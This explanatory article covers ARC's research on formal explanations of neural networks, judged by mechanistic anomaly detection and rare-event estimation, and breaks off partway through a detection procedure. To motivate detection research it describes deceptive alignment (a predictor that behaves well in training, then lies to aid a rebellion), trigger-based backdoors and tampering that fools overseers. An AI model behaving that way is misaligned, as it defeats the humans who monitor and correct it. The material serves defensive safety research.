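# Judging interpretability explanations by mechanistic anomaly detection and rare-event estimation

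## What is a formal explanation of a neural network, and why judge it by a use?

A formal explanation of a neural network is a mathematical object, written π, that specifies how the network's weights and input distribution produce some behaviour, in a form an algorithm can use. The idea belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internals of trained models to find the causes of their behaviour. Most interpretability researchers want explanations that a person can follow, but a formal explanation can be as large and unreadable as the network itself. This is because it is meant for a program, which uses it to compute something, such as the probability of a particular output.

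The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has done the most to develop the idea. Paul Christiano founded the small non-profit in 2021 to work on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. ARC's researchers cannot yet explain a large network in this sense. Among the small test networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest that they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

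### Weights, inputs and behaviour

A neural network is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into an output. The numbers $\theta$ are its weights, which training has set. An input distribution $D$ gives the probability of each input. A behaviour, for present purposes, is any quantity that these two determine, and the simplest example is an average score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[s(f_\theta(x))],$$

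where $s$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One network in AlgZoo has 432 weights. It takes a sequence of ten numbers and picks out the position of the second largest, and on numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) it succeeds 95.3% of the time. The behaviour to explain is that figure. Guessing would yield 10%.

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano called an explanation mechanistic if it explains a network's outputs from the weights and the input distribution alone. Such an explanation should be possible because the history of training has no further influence on what the network computes once the weights are fixed. He set aside what he called the teleological explanation, that the network succeeds because its trainers selected it for success.

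Nobody can write down the distribution of animal photographs the way they can write down a Gaussian. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes putting a second network, which turns random noise into pictures of animals, in front of the first and treating the pair as a single network whose input is the noise. The input distribution then has an exact definition, but π also has to cover the picture generator.

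### Accounts, proofs and heuristic explanations

Chris Olah and colleagues described a circuit in an image-recognition network in which one neuron, an "early curve detector", feeds another, a "late curve detector". A person who looks at the weights between them can reasonably explain that the later neuron responds to curves because the earlier one does. Most people practise interpretability this way. The explanation gives insight, but a program cannot compute anything from it, and it does not specify how often the later neuron will respond.

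A proof would leave nothing open, but ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that it would have to rule out too much. For example, it would have to rule out every possible interference with the first neuron's signal, including another neuron that acts as an "anti-early curve detector" and cancels it. Each interaction between parts of the network also leaves an error term, for which the proof has to assume the worst. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on a simple algorithmic task and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checks every input and gives the tightest bound. The best available bound gets looser as the proofs get shorter, and the shortest proof establishes only that the network is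 at least 0% accurate.

ARC concludes that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, fundamentally because it is very hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, a good cryptographic hash function is a circuit that scrambles its input so that the output looks random. People treat the output as random, but ARC considers it infeasible to prove that it is.

In a heuristic explanation, unlike in a proof, we assume there is no further structure until someone points some out, and make a best guess in the meantime. No one has reported an anti-early curve detector, so we proceed as if there were none. If someone finds one, the conclusion changes. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible, meaning it is open to revision in a way that a proof is not.

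Such guesses rely mainly on the presumption of independence (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*), which estimates $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ as $\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$ when nothing is known about how two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are related. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so the chance that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime should be about $1/\ln^2 N$. This estimate needs correcting because a prime $x$ above 2 is odd, which makes $x+2$ odd too and therefore more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same multiplication gives the same estimate for $x$ and $x+1$, but there it is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

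Christiano and colleagues contrast two programs, a proof verifier and a heuristic estimator. The verifier takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. The estimator takes a quantity and any set of arguments, including the empty set, and always returns a number. It accepts a set because no single argument is conclusive, and one may give a reason to raise the estimate while another gives a reason to lower it.

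A circuit with three inputs is enough to show an estimate going wrong and an explanation putting it right. ARC gives the example

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3),$$

where $\wedge$ means AND and each input is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Call the first bracket $A$ and the second $B$. Each is 1 with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. If we presume that they are independent, the whole circuit outputs 1 with probability

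$$\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}.$$

The truth is $\tfrac18$, because the output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1, which is one case out of eight. The error comes from $x_2$, which feeds both brackets. Whenever $A$ is 1, $x_2$ must be 1 as well, and then $B$ depends on $x_3$ alone. So the second factor should be $\tfrac12$:

$$P(A) \cdot P(B \mid A) = \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac18.$$

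Here π amounts to the observation that the two brackets share an input. A program can use this to correct the estimate without running the circuit. Running the circuit on a few thousand random inputs would also give an estimate near $\tfrac18$, but would reveal nothing about $x_2$. ARC now calls the first kind of estimate a mechanistic estimate, meaning one that an algorithm deduces from a network's structure without assuming that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. ARC uses the term almost interchangeably with "heuristic explanation", although "mechanistic estimate" refers more naturally to the resulting number.

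Presuming independence can make an estimate too high or too low. Christiano and colleagues give another three-input circuit for which multiplication gives $\tfrac{30}{64}$, but the true value is $\tfrac{16}{64}$. A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each either $+1$ or $-1$ and nothing more is known, so the best guess for their sum is 0. If someone proves that $A = 1$, the best guess rises to 1. But if $B$ and $C are both $-1$, the sum is $-1$, and the new guess is further from it than the old one. So an argument cannot be judged by whether it improves the estimate in a single case.

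### The diamond in the vault

ARC wants such explanations for safety reasons, and it usually illustrates the problem with a story. Operators use a model to protect a diamond in a vault. The model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour under a given plan, and the operators carry out only plans for which the predicted footage shows the diamond in place. When the footage shows a diamond, it is nearly always because the diamond is there. But the footage would look the same if the plan tampered with the cameras, or if a thief swapped the diamond for a fake between two frames. People who see only the footage would approve the plan in all of these cases.

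The model should, however, produce its predictions differently in the two cases. Normally, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. After a swap, it stays the same because the thief studied the diamond and built something that reflects light the same way. If the model predicts the footage correctly in both cases, its computation very probably depends on which case holds. ARC therefore hopes that an algorithm could tell the cases apart even when someone watching the footage cannot.

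Bad behaviour can also go undetected throughout testing. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different aim later. Christiano's example is a video predictor that aims to maximise the number of paperclips made. It predicts accurately in training so that it will be kept in service. Once deployed, it gives false predictions when they would help a robot rebellion that would lead to more paperclips. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the simpler example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* singles out deceptive alignment as a particularly dangerous case for adversarial training, the usual remedy, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the misbehaviour away. The search may never find the input that triggers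 the bad behaviour.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour built into a model that appears only on inputs containing a particular trigger. Backdoors are convenient for testing detection methods because they don't require the model to scheme. Whoever trains the model can insert one deliberately, even in a tiny network, and then knows exactly which inputs activate it. Backdoors can also be very hard to find. ARC considers a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048. Because nobody has factored this 617-digit number, the developers could not write down the trigger or test for it.

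This requires a way to tell which outputs are catastrophic, so ARC often assumes a catastrophe detector, a function $C$ that marks a model's output as catastrophic (1) or not (0). It could be built from a group of language models that investigate each output at length. For a model $M$, the average $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))]$ is the probability of a catastrophe on the distribution $D$. $C$ may take much longer to run than $M$, which would make it impractical to check every output in daily use. A capable enough model might also produce catastrophic outputs that $C$ marks as 0, just as camera tampering misleads the operators of the vault.

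### What would make an explanation good?

Suppose the guard's footage shows a diamond in 99.9% of cases, and someone supplies an explanation π of this result. Whether π is a good explanation depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to recover the 99.9%, π can treat real safety and camera tampering as the same, since both put a diamond on the screen. Such an explanation can't be used to detect tampering, even if its average is exact. Another explanation might distinguish the two and get the average right to within a tenth of a percentage point, but still not show whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten thousand or one in ten billion.

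We should judge explanations by their uses because "explains well" is vague until we say what the explanation must make possible. Once we have said that, we can check whether it succeeds. Christiano made this point about interpretability in general in his 2022 post. He thought the field benefits from "downstream" tasks that let outsiders tell whether researchers are making progress, and he suggested several. The cleanest was detecting inputs that trigger a backdoor. A more natural one concerns a language model writing a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may lack the correct answer, or it may have the answer and be writing a character who does not know it. Given many examples of the first kind, a good method should detect when an example is of the second kind.

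His modest remark concerned how to measure progress, and ARC later took the idea further. Its researchers found that it was still unclear what would count as explaining a model's behaviour well enough, so they set two concrete tasks for an explanation to solve. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging an input on which a model's output looks normal but is produced by a different mechanism from the usual one, as when the footage shows a diamond because of tampering. Low probability estimation (LPE) means estimating the probability of a model output that is too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size. Both tasks are motivated by an older aim, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report its knowledge of the world rather than what would look right to a human observer. ARC's published map of its research presents heuristic explanations as a means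 to MAD and LPE, and those two tasks as routes to safer models.

A use can be too easy to be a good test of an explanation. If the task is to estimate one number, π can contain that number, and an algorithm that copies it out will score perfectly without understanding the network. ARC noticed this problem in its first attempt at a standard for estimates, and responded by requiring good answers on average over many randomly chosen questions. So the use has to be broad enough that doing well requires something like an understanding of the network's structure.

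Another approach is to look for a general theory of explanation before choosing a use. Christiano and colleagues do this in "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence", where the main open problem is to find a heuristic estimator that captures intuitively valid uses of the presumption without also accepting spurious arguments. The paper leaves applications to machine learning to an appendix. It recalls how much mathematics and computer science gained from an exact definition of proof, and its authors hope for something similar here. An explanation can also be scored without naming a use, for instance by counting how many bits of surprise it removes. In the post on anomaly detection, Christiano expected to go back and forth between the two approaches, using the application to clarify what "explanation" should mean and the formal work to find out whether the application was feasible. He added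 that if anomaly detection proved unworkable, ARC would probably stay interested in the link between explanations and latent knowledge.

The two tasks no longer have equal standing. In a more recent overview, an ARC researcher, giving only personal views, describes estimating rare catastrophes as central to the plan and anomaly detection as optional. Work on anomaly detection is mostly on hold because nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

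## How are explanations judged when no use is specified?

Several criteria for judging explanations of neural networks do not depend on what the explanation is for. Compact proofs and surprise accounting both favour explanations that are short and leave little unexplained. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by experimenting on the network itself. ARC's coherence conditions apply to the heuristic estimator, the program that turns explanations into numbers.

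### Compact proofs

Someone who understands how a network works can skip cases when proving something about it, so better understanding should give a shorter proof, or a stronger conclusion from a proof of the same length. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer and a single attention head, the component that sets how much each position in the input contributes to the output. The team trained 151 transformers from different random starting points, and on average these models get 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

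The head in these networks learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest number in the input gets most of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

Each proof gives a lower bound $b$ on a network's accuracy. It consists of a program that computes $b$ from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. The argument is short compared with the computation, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program does.

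| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof uses the fact that if one of these one-layer networks is right on certain simpler inputs, each containing at most three different numbers from the original input, it is also right on the original. The number of cases to check then grows with $64^3$ instead of $64^4$. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of a number, so the program can check only the worst case among all sufficiently small numbers.

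A toy example shows how error terms loosen the bounds. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, $y$ and $-y$, where $y$ can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0. But someone who bounds each term separately has to allow for $y = 0$ in the first and $y = 10$ in the second, and can prove only that the score is at least $-10$. For cases like this, the researchers use the averaging trick in the table. Before taking the worst case, they move the part of one term that depends mainly on $y$ to the other term, where it cancels. This doubles the accuracy they can prove for about the same amount of work.

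They had no such trick for errors without a visible pattern. The matrix that controls attention in these networks is nearly rank one, so one list of row weights and one list of column weights reproduce almost all of it. Its largest component is hundreds of times the size of the next. The matrix is a product of several others, and the researchers tried simplifying each of those in the same way. Each simplification left a small error. But a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine, and that worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting accuracy bound was trivial. The researchers suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such noise doesn't build up from layer to layer.

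The results support a link between understanding and proof. Among sub-cubic proofs that treat the attention matrix as rank one, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention matrix was closer to rank one, even at a fixed proof length. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this relationship accounted for 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to score causal explanations from any source for both accuracy and simplicity. However, the method gives two separate scores and no way to weigh one against the other. For example, it can't determine whether a proof of 95% accuracy in $2^{25}$ operations is a better explanation than a proof of 70% in $2^{21}$. A loose bound is also ambiguous, since the researcher may have misunderstood the network or may be unable to prove that some noise is harmless.

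Using estimates instead of bounds avoids the second problem. ARC, which funded the work on proofs, produced a heuristic explanation of the same kind of network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy.

### Surprise accounting

ARC's surprise accounting deals with the missing exchange rate by measuring both quantities in bits. An event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin that lands heads carries one bit. The score of an explanation is

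$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation},$$

and lower is better. The first term counts how often something in the explanation just happened to work out. It plays the part of proof length. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who has the explanation, and corresponds to the tightness of the bound.

ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, with seven AND or OR gates in each, and one last gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

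Without an explanation, each of the $2^8 = 256$ inputs is as likely to give FALSE as TRUE. Each TRUE counts as one bit and the absent explanation as zero, so the total is $0 + 256 = 256$ bits.

A very simple explanation is that the last gate is an OR. Random inputs make an OR gate output TRUE three times out of four. It costs one bit to state that the gate is an OR and not an AND, and each TRUE is now less surprising:

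$$1 + 256\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 107.25 \text{ bits}.$$

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the layer nearest the circuit's inputs, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, so the two signals are always opposite and their correlation is $-1$. In later layers, either both have a NOT gate or neither does. Roughly speaking, the opposition survives a layer if one of the paired gates is an AND and the other an OR, and disappears if they are the same. Nobody has yet pointed out a pattern in the gates, so both cases count as equally likely and the correlation halves at each layer. At the last gate it is $-0.125$. An OR gate whose two inputs have correlation $\rho$, and are each TRUE half the time, outputs TRUE with probability $0.75 - \rho/4$, which here is 0.78125. There are 15 pairs at one bit each, plus the bit for the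 last gate:

$$16 + 256\log_2(1/0.78125) \approx 107.17 \text{ bits}.$$

Those 15 extra bits reduced the remaining surprise by only slightly more than 15 bits, but they prepare the last step. This step is to notice that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa, which adds seven more bits to the explanation. By De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A and B)" into "(not A) or (not B)", the bottom half must compute the exact opposite of the top half. For any input, one of the two is therefore TRUE, so the OR of both is always TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is $23 + 0 = 23$ bits.

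ARC hopes to find explanations of real networks by using gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains the networks, to reduce total surprise. The example suggests that this could fail if the search looks only for large gains. It would miss the pattern of NOT gates, which is essential to the final explanation but improves the score by less than a tenth of a bit.

Unlike compact proofs, surprise accounting also offers a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The designer of the example circuit chose the top half at random and then copied its negation into the bottom half, so there is no further structure to find unless some arose by chance. Under this rule, even a lookup table would be acceptable as an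 explanation of how a network recalls facts, provided that no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

Christiano and colleagues gave an early version of the score in their 2022 paper, the logarithm of the behaviour's estimated probability minus the explanation's length. They thought this exact form unreasonable because length is a poor measure of how surprising an explanation is. For instance, a proof that checks all $2^n$ inputs only replaces one unexplained fact with $2^n$ smaller ones, since each check seems to succeed by coincidence.

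The remaining difficulty is choosing the reference class, the set of circuits that counts as typical. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit only if AND and OR are the only possibilities and equally likely. If each gate could instead be any of the 16 functions of two inputs, the same statement takes four bits, and the OR explanation scores 110.25. The pattern of NOT gates still takes 15 bits to state, but it no longer helps, because two gates picked at random from the 16 preserve no correlation on average. Adding it raises the total to 125.25. The full explanation, at 47 bits, still scores best by a wide margin, but the two middle explanations have swapped ranks, even though the circuit and its behaviour are the same.

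Nobody has a principled way to choose the class. ARC's researchers acknowledge that their choice was somewhat arbitrary. They want to allow explanations that use other classes, or several at once, and they regard the choice as an unsolved obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. Choosing a class must be even harder for a trained network, because it is much less clear what a typical set of weights would be.

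### Causal scrubbing

Interpretability researchers more often test an explanation by experiment. They alter the parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant and check whether the behaviour stays the same. For example, Gross and colleagues set to zero the terms through which the order of the four numbers affects attention. Average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, which supports their view that order is irrelevant.

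Lawrence Chan and colleagues developed a more systematic version, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The researcher writes a hypothesis specifying which features of the input matter to each part of the network, then replaces each part's activity with its activity on a different input, chosen at random from those that share those features with the original. If no features are supposed to matter to a part, any input can be used. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should not change the network's average score, and success is usually measured by how much of the score remains.

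One hypothesis might be that the attention head's output depends only on the largest number in the input. To test this, the tester runs the network on 12, 40, 7, 25 but replaces the head's output with the one it produces for 3, 40, 18, 40. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 40. If the network often fails to do so, the hypothesis is wrong.

Passing shows less, since this hypothesis would probably pass even though it doesn't explain how the head finds the largest number. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters to every part of the model permits no swaps, so it passes perfectly but explains nothing. Someone has to decide how specific a hypothesis must be and how much loss of score is acceptable. The score is also an average over sampled inputs, so gains on some inputs can hide losses on others, and inputs too rare to appear in the sample don't affect it.

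Compact proofs are similar to this test but stricter. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", in which the unexplained parts take the values that harm performance most. Causal scrubbing gives those parts random but realistic values, so it avoids the runaway error terms, but passing it guarantees nothing about the worst case.

### Coherence conditions

Instead of scoring explanations one at a time, one can ask what any reasonable program for using them would have to do. Write $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$ for a heuristic estimator's estimate of a quantity $Y$ given a set of arguments $\Pi$. Christiano and colleagues listed six conditions in 2022:

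- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear: the estimate of a weighted sum of quantities is the same weighted sum of their separate estimates.
- The estimator respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that $Y \ge 0$ can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
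- The estimator presumes independence unless an argument gives a reason to think that two quantities are related.

The last two conditions are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". But the conditions still exclude some plausible estimators, such as one that accepts only proven bounds and returns the midpoint between them. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nothing more can be proved about either. The products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ each lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator returns $\tfrac12$ for each. These four estimates add up to 2, but the products always add up to 1, so the estimator is not linear.

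According to the paper, no known estimator meets all six conditions. The paper's best attempt tracks whichever correlations in a circuit are pointed out in the arguments, and often returns probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, and for the sum it is 90. The sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$ turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The next is 4, which brings it back to 90, and after all twenty digits it is 78, the exact answer. Someone who could tell in advance that the estimate would fall should have lowered it at the start. As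 a condition on $\mathbb{G}$, which the paper calls iterated estimation, this becomes

$$\mathbb{G}(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi') = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi') \quad \text{whenever } \Pi' \subseteq \Pi.$$

When an estimator has only some of the arguments, its estimate of what it would output given all of them should equal its current estimate. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates also not help predict its error on $Y$.

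ARC found two faults in these conditions. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation just by adding a special rule for expressions that contain $\mathbb{G}$ itself. The conditions also concern the estimator's predictions about its own code, so they give little guidance on what it should output for simple quantities.

The researchers therefore tried a condition on average errors over a known distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of problems. For a chosen predictor $X$, they required

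$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi))\,X\big] = 0,$$

which means that no multiple of $X$ would improve the estimate on average. Linear regression has this property, so it seemed a natural way to merge several estimates into one. It failed in both cases they studied. One was the expected product of many correlated Gaussian variables. There, Christiano and colleagues proved that finding the right regression weights is #P-hard, at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic puzzle, for which no efficient method is known.

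The other case was the permanent of a matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the permanent is $ad + bc$. Presuming independence in different ways gives three rough estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of all entries:

$$R = \tfrac12(a+b)(c+d), \quad C = \tfrac12(a+c)(b+d), \quad S = \tfrac18(a+b+c+d)^2.$$

If the entries are independent standard Gaussians, regression merges these into $0.8(R + C) - 0.4S$. When $a = 1$ and the other entries are 0, the permanent, $R$ and $C$ are all 0, but $S$ is $\tfrac18$, so the merged estimate is $-0.05$, even though a matrix with non-negative entries can't have a negative permanent. A more sensible merger for such matrices, $RC/S$, gives 0 here, but it fails the accuracy condition over any natural distribution of matrices. ARC concluded that accuracy was the wrong way to formalize the principle, and left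 open how to formalize it instead.

ARC singles out two of the conditions, linearity and respect for proofs, as having held up over time. But some estimators satisfy both and still behave unreasonably. ARC has since worked mostly on modelling the activity inside networks directly.

### The case for a general theory first

A general theory could still be the right goal. An ARC researcher argues for one in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), a critical post by former colleague David Matolcsi. In the commenter's personal view, the best reason to support ARC's research is the prospect of a formal framework for heuristic arguments, developed far enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, rather than ARC's detailed plan for safe AI or the chance of a lucky by-product. The commenter thinks such a framework would very probably be useful for something, just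 as a complete human-readable account of a network would be. Anomaly detection and the estimation of rare outputs would then be proofs of concept that ARC could revise.

ARC's history gives this some support, since a theory built only for anomaly detection would have lost much of its purpose once ARC made that use optional. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) reports little recent work on how explanations would improve training, because the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. If that is right, most of the work is the same whichever use comes later, which is also a practical argument for finding explanations first.

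A mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC came to accept part of this view in 2025. The mathematician had left ARC convinced that it was trying to combine two unrelated things, logical proof and statistical modelling. Both apply to prime numbers, but the mathematician had reasoned that this did not imply a joint theory, just as nobody infers that there must be a joint theory of chemistry and information because chemists and information theorists are both interested in DNA.

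The change of mind came from ARC's "no-coincidence principle", the conjecture that whenever a circuit does something that would be extremely improbable for a random function, there is a reason in its structure. For example, suppose a circuit with a five-bit output never produces 00000. A logical reason could be that its last step always sets the final bit to 1. A statistical reason could be that the final bit depends on only three of the inputs. Those inputs have just eight possible combinations, so the bit could be 1 for all of them by chance, with probability $1/256$. In general, a full list of reasons would have to include both kinds and combinations of them, and no existing theory covers that.

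The mathematician still expected the most ambitious versions to fail. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof in a given system, so some reasons will never be found. Cryptography can also hide a reason from anyone without the key. The mathematician thought that ARC's results did not yet show that the field was productive, and recommended more work on particular systems and less on universal questions.

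Those who want to fix a use first can grant nearly all of this, but they object that a framework "good enough to be useful for something" has no pass mark. For example, the cubic proof of 95.31% accuracy is good enough for a developer who needs the network to be right nine times out of ten, but useless to one who can tolerate at most one failure in a million, because it leaves room for failure on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. The proof does not determine which developer's standard to apply. ARC made a related point about estimators when it said that, without a formal question, researchers are left with vague, subjective ones about what a reasonable estimator would do. However, its remedy at the time was better coherence conditions, so the remark supports precise goals more than it supports any particular use.

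Surprise accounting is the best counterexample, since its stopping rule is defined without reference to a use. But applying the rule requires a reference class and a measure of how much optimisation went into the behaviour. ARC had both for the Boolean circuit because one of its researchers built the circuit.

In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, a request for a specific use exposed a gap that had been easy to put off while the goal was just a framework useful for something. A critic asked the ARC researcher for a goal that would count as a general framework, have many applications, and not require a theory of "empirical regularities". These are facts that a network learns from its training data but that nothing inside the network can explain, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". After talking with others, the researcher conceded that no realistic safety application could avoid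 these regularities. The only candidate they had found was estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe when both the inputs and the catastrophe have exact mathematical definitions, and they did not find it compelling.

ARC's current position lies between the two views. According to a 2026 comment in the same discussion from someone who had returned to ARC, the aim is now to explain everything about purely computational systems, meaning ones with no data from an unknown source. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, ARC wants a single explanation of roughly the same size that lets an estimator answer typical questions about the network. For example, the estimator should estimate how much less likely a chess-playing model is to win after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than someone could by playing out a number of games. An explanation can fail this standard even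 though the standard is not tied to any one application. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet is wrong, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

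## How could an explanation reveal normal behaviour with an abnormal cause?

To detect a mechanistic anomaly, an algorithm has to determine whether the usual mechanism produced a model's output on one particular input.

### The formal problem

ARC's 2022 post on the subject states the problem in terms of a function $f$, a training set $D$ and a new input $x^*$. The function combines a model with some numerical property of its output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. $D$ is a trusted set, in which the behaviour has a good cause in all or nearly all cases. The values of $f$ on $D$ vary around a mean, and the question is how much of the deviation

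$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on $D$, and how much from new ones.

Suppose $f(x) = u(x) + v(x)$, where $u$ comes from the ordinary mechanism and $v$ from a backdoor. On $D$, $u$ takes all values between $-2$ and $2$ equally often, and $v$ is 0 except on one input in a million, where it is 1.5. The mean of $f$ is then almost exactly 0. Suppose a new input $x^*$ gives $f(x^*) = 1.5$. The ordinary mechanism accounts for the whole deviation from the mean if $u(x^*) = 1.5$ and $v(x^*) = 0$, but for none of it if $u(x^*) = 0$ and $v(x^*) = 1.5$. The output is the same in both cases, and 1.5 is an unremarkable value of $f$, so a detector has to examine how $f$ produced it.

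Ordinary outlier detection would not help here. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu explained how it differs from mechanistic anomaly detection. A factory that can't define a bad widget can still measure its widgets and discard any that are several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The same test on a model's inputs would show whether $x^*$ is unusual, but a model can process an unusual input through an ordinary mechanism. A network that has learned to add can use the same algorithm on numbers larger than any in its training data, in which case there is no mechanistic anomaly to flag. An input can also look ordinary and still activate a backdoor.

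The detector has one advantage over someone who inspects a model before its release, because it receives the suspicious input. If an attacker uses the RSA-2048 backdoor, for example, the detector's input contains the trigger, and it only needs to flag that something unusual is happening. Christiano expected this to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor without the trigger.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) studies a practical case in which a defender receives a trained network and a trusted set but knows nothing about how the network was trained. It uses influence functions to compare mechanisms, measuring how far the network's behaviour on two samples depends on the same weights.

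The problem would be hopeless if two mechanisms could produce the same output and no efficient algorithm could tell which had done so. Alignment Research Center's 2022 post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether this can happen. Christiano's favourite test case comes from number theory. If $n$ is prime, then $x^n$ and $x$ leave the same remainder on division by $n$, for every whole number $x$. A program can use this property to test whether $n$ is prime. But 561, which is $3 \times 11 \times 17$, also passes for every $x$, as do the other Carmichael numbers. A number can therefore pass because it is prime or because it is a Carmichael number, and a slightly better test can tell which. In the discussion of the post, Christiano wrote that he knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no efficient way to tell them apart. He did not know whether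 this was luck or a general principle.

### Leaving out the bad reasons

The simplest detector gives a heuristic estimator only the usual reason for a behaviour. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a circuit $C$ that takes three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and outputs 1 whenever $b$ is at least as large as the other two, but also whenever $a = c$. One such circuit checks whether the larger of $a$ and $b$ equals the larger of $b$ and $c$. It outputs 1 on 2, 9, 4, where both maxima are 9, and on 7, 3, 7, where both are 7.

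Let π be the proof that $C$ outputs 1 whenever $b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$. Given π, the estimator gives an estimate of 1 on the input 2, 9, 4. On 7, 3, 7, π does not apply. The estimator is not allowed to run the circuit, so it has little basis for predicting that the two numbers match, and its estimate is low. The circuit still outputs 1, and the gap between estimate and output shows that the output has a cause π does not describe. Christiano and colleagues define anomalies in neural networks in the same way, with a low loss (error score) in place of the output 1.

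In this example π contains one reason, and it is a good one. An explanation of a real model's behaviour could contain thousands, and some could be bad. Even if nobody has tampered with a camera in $D$, the model may treat tampering as possible, so the best explanation of its predictions would include tampering along with everything else. Checking whether π covers $x^*$ would then let tampering through. Christiano's 2022 procedure is designed for this situation:

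1. Find an explanation π of the behaviour on $D$, for example that the model often predicts the diamond will appear safe.
2. Choose a number ε larger than the total probability of all bad reasons on $D$.
3. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning every part of π that keeps some of its mechanisms and drops the others. Call a sub-explanation plausibly good if it accounts for at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the behaviour on $D$.
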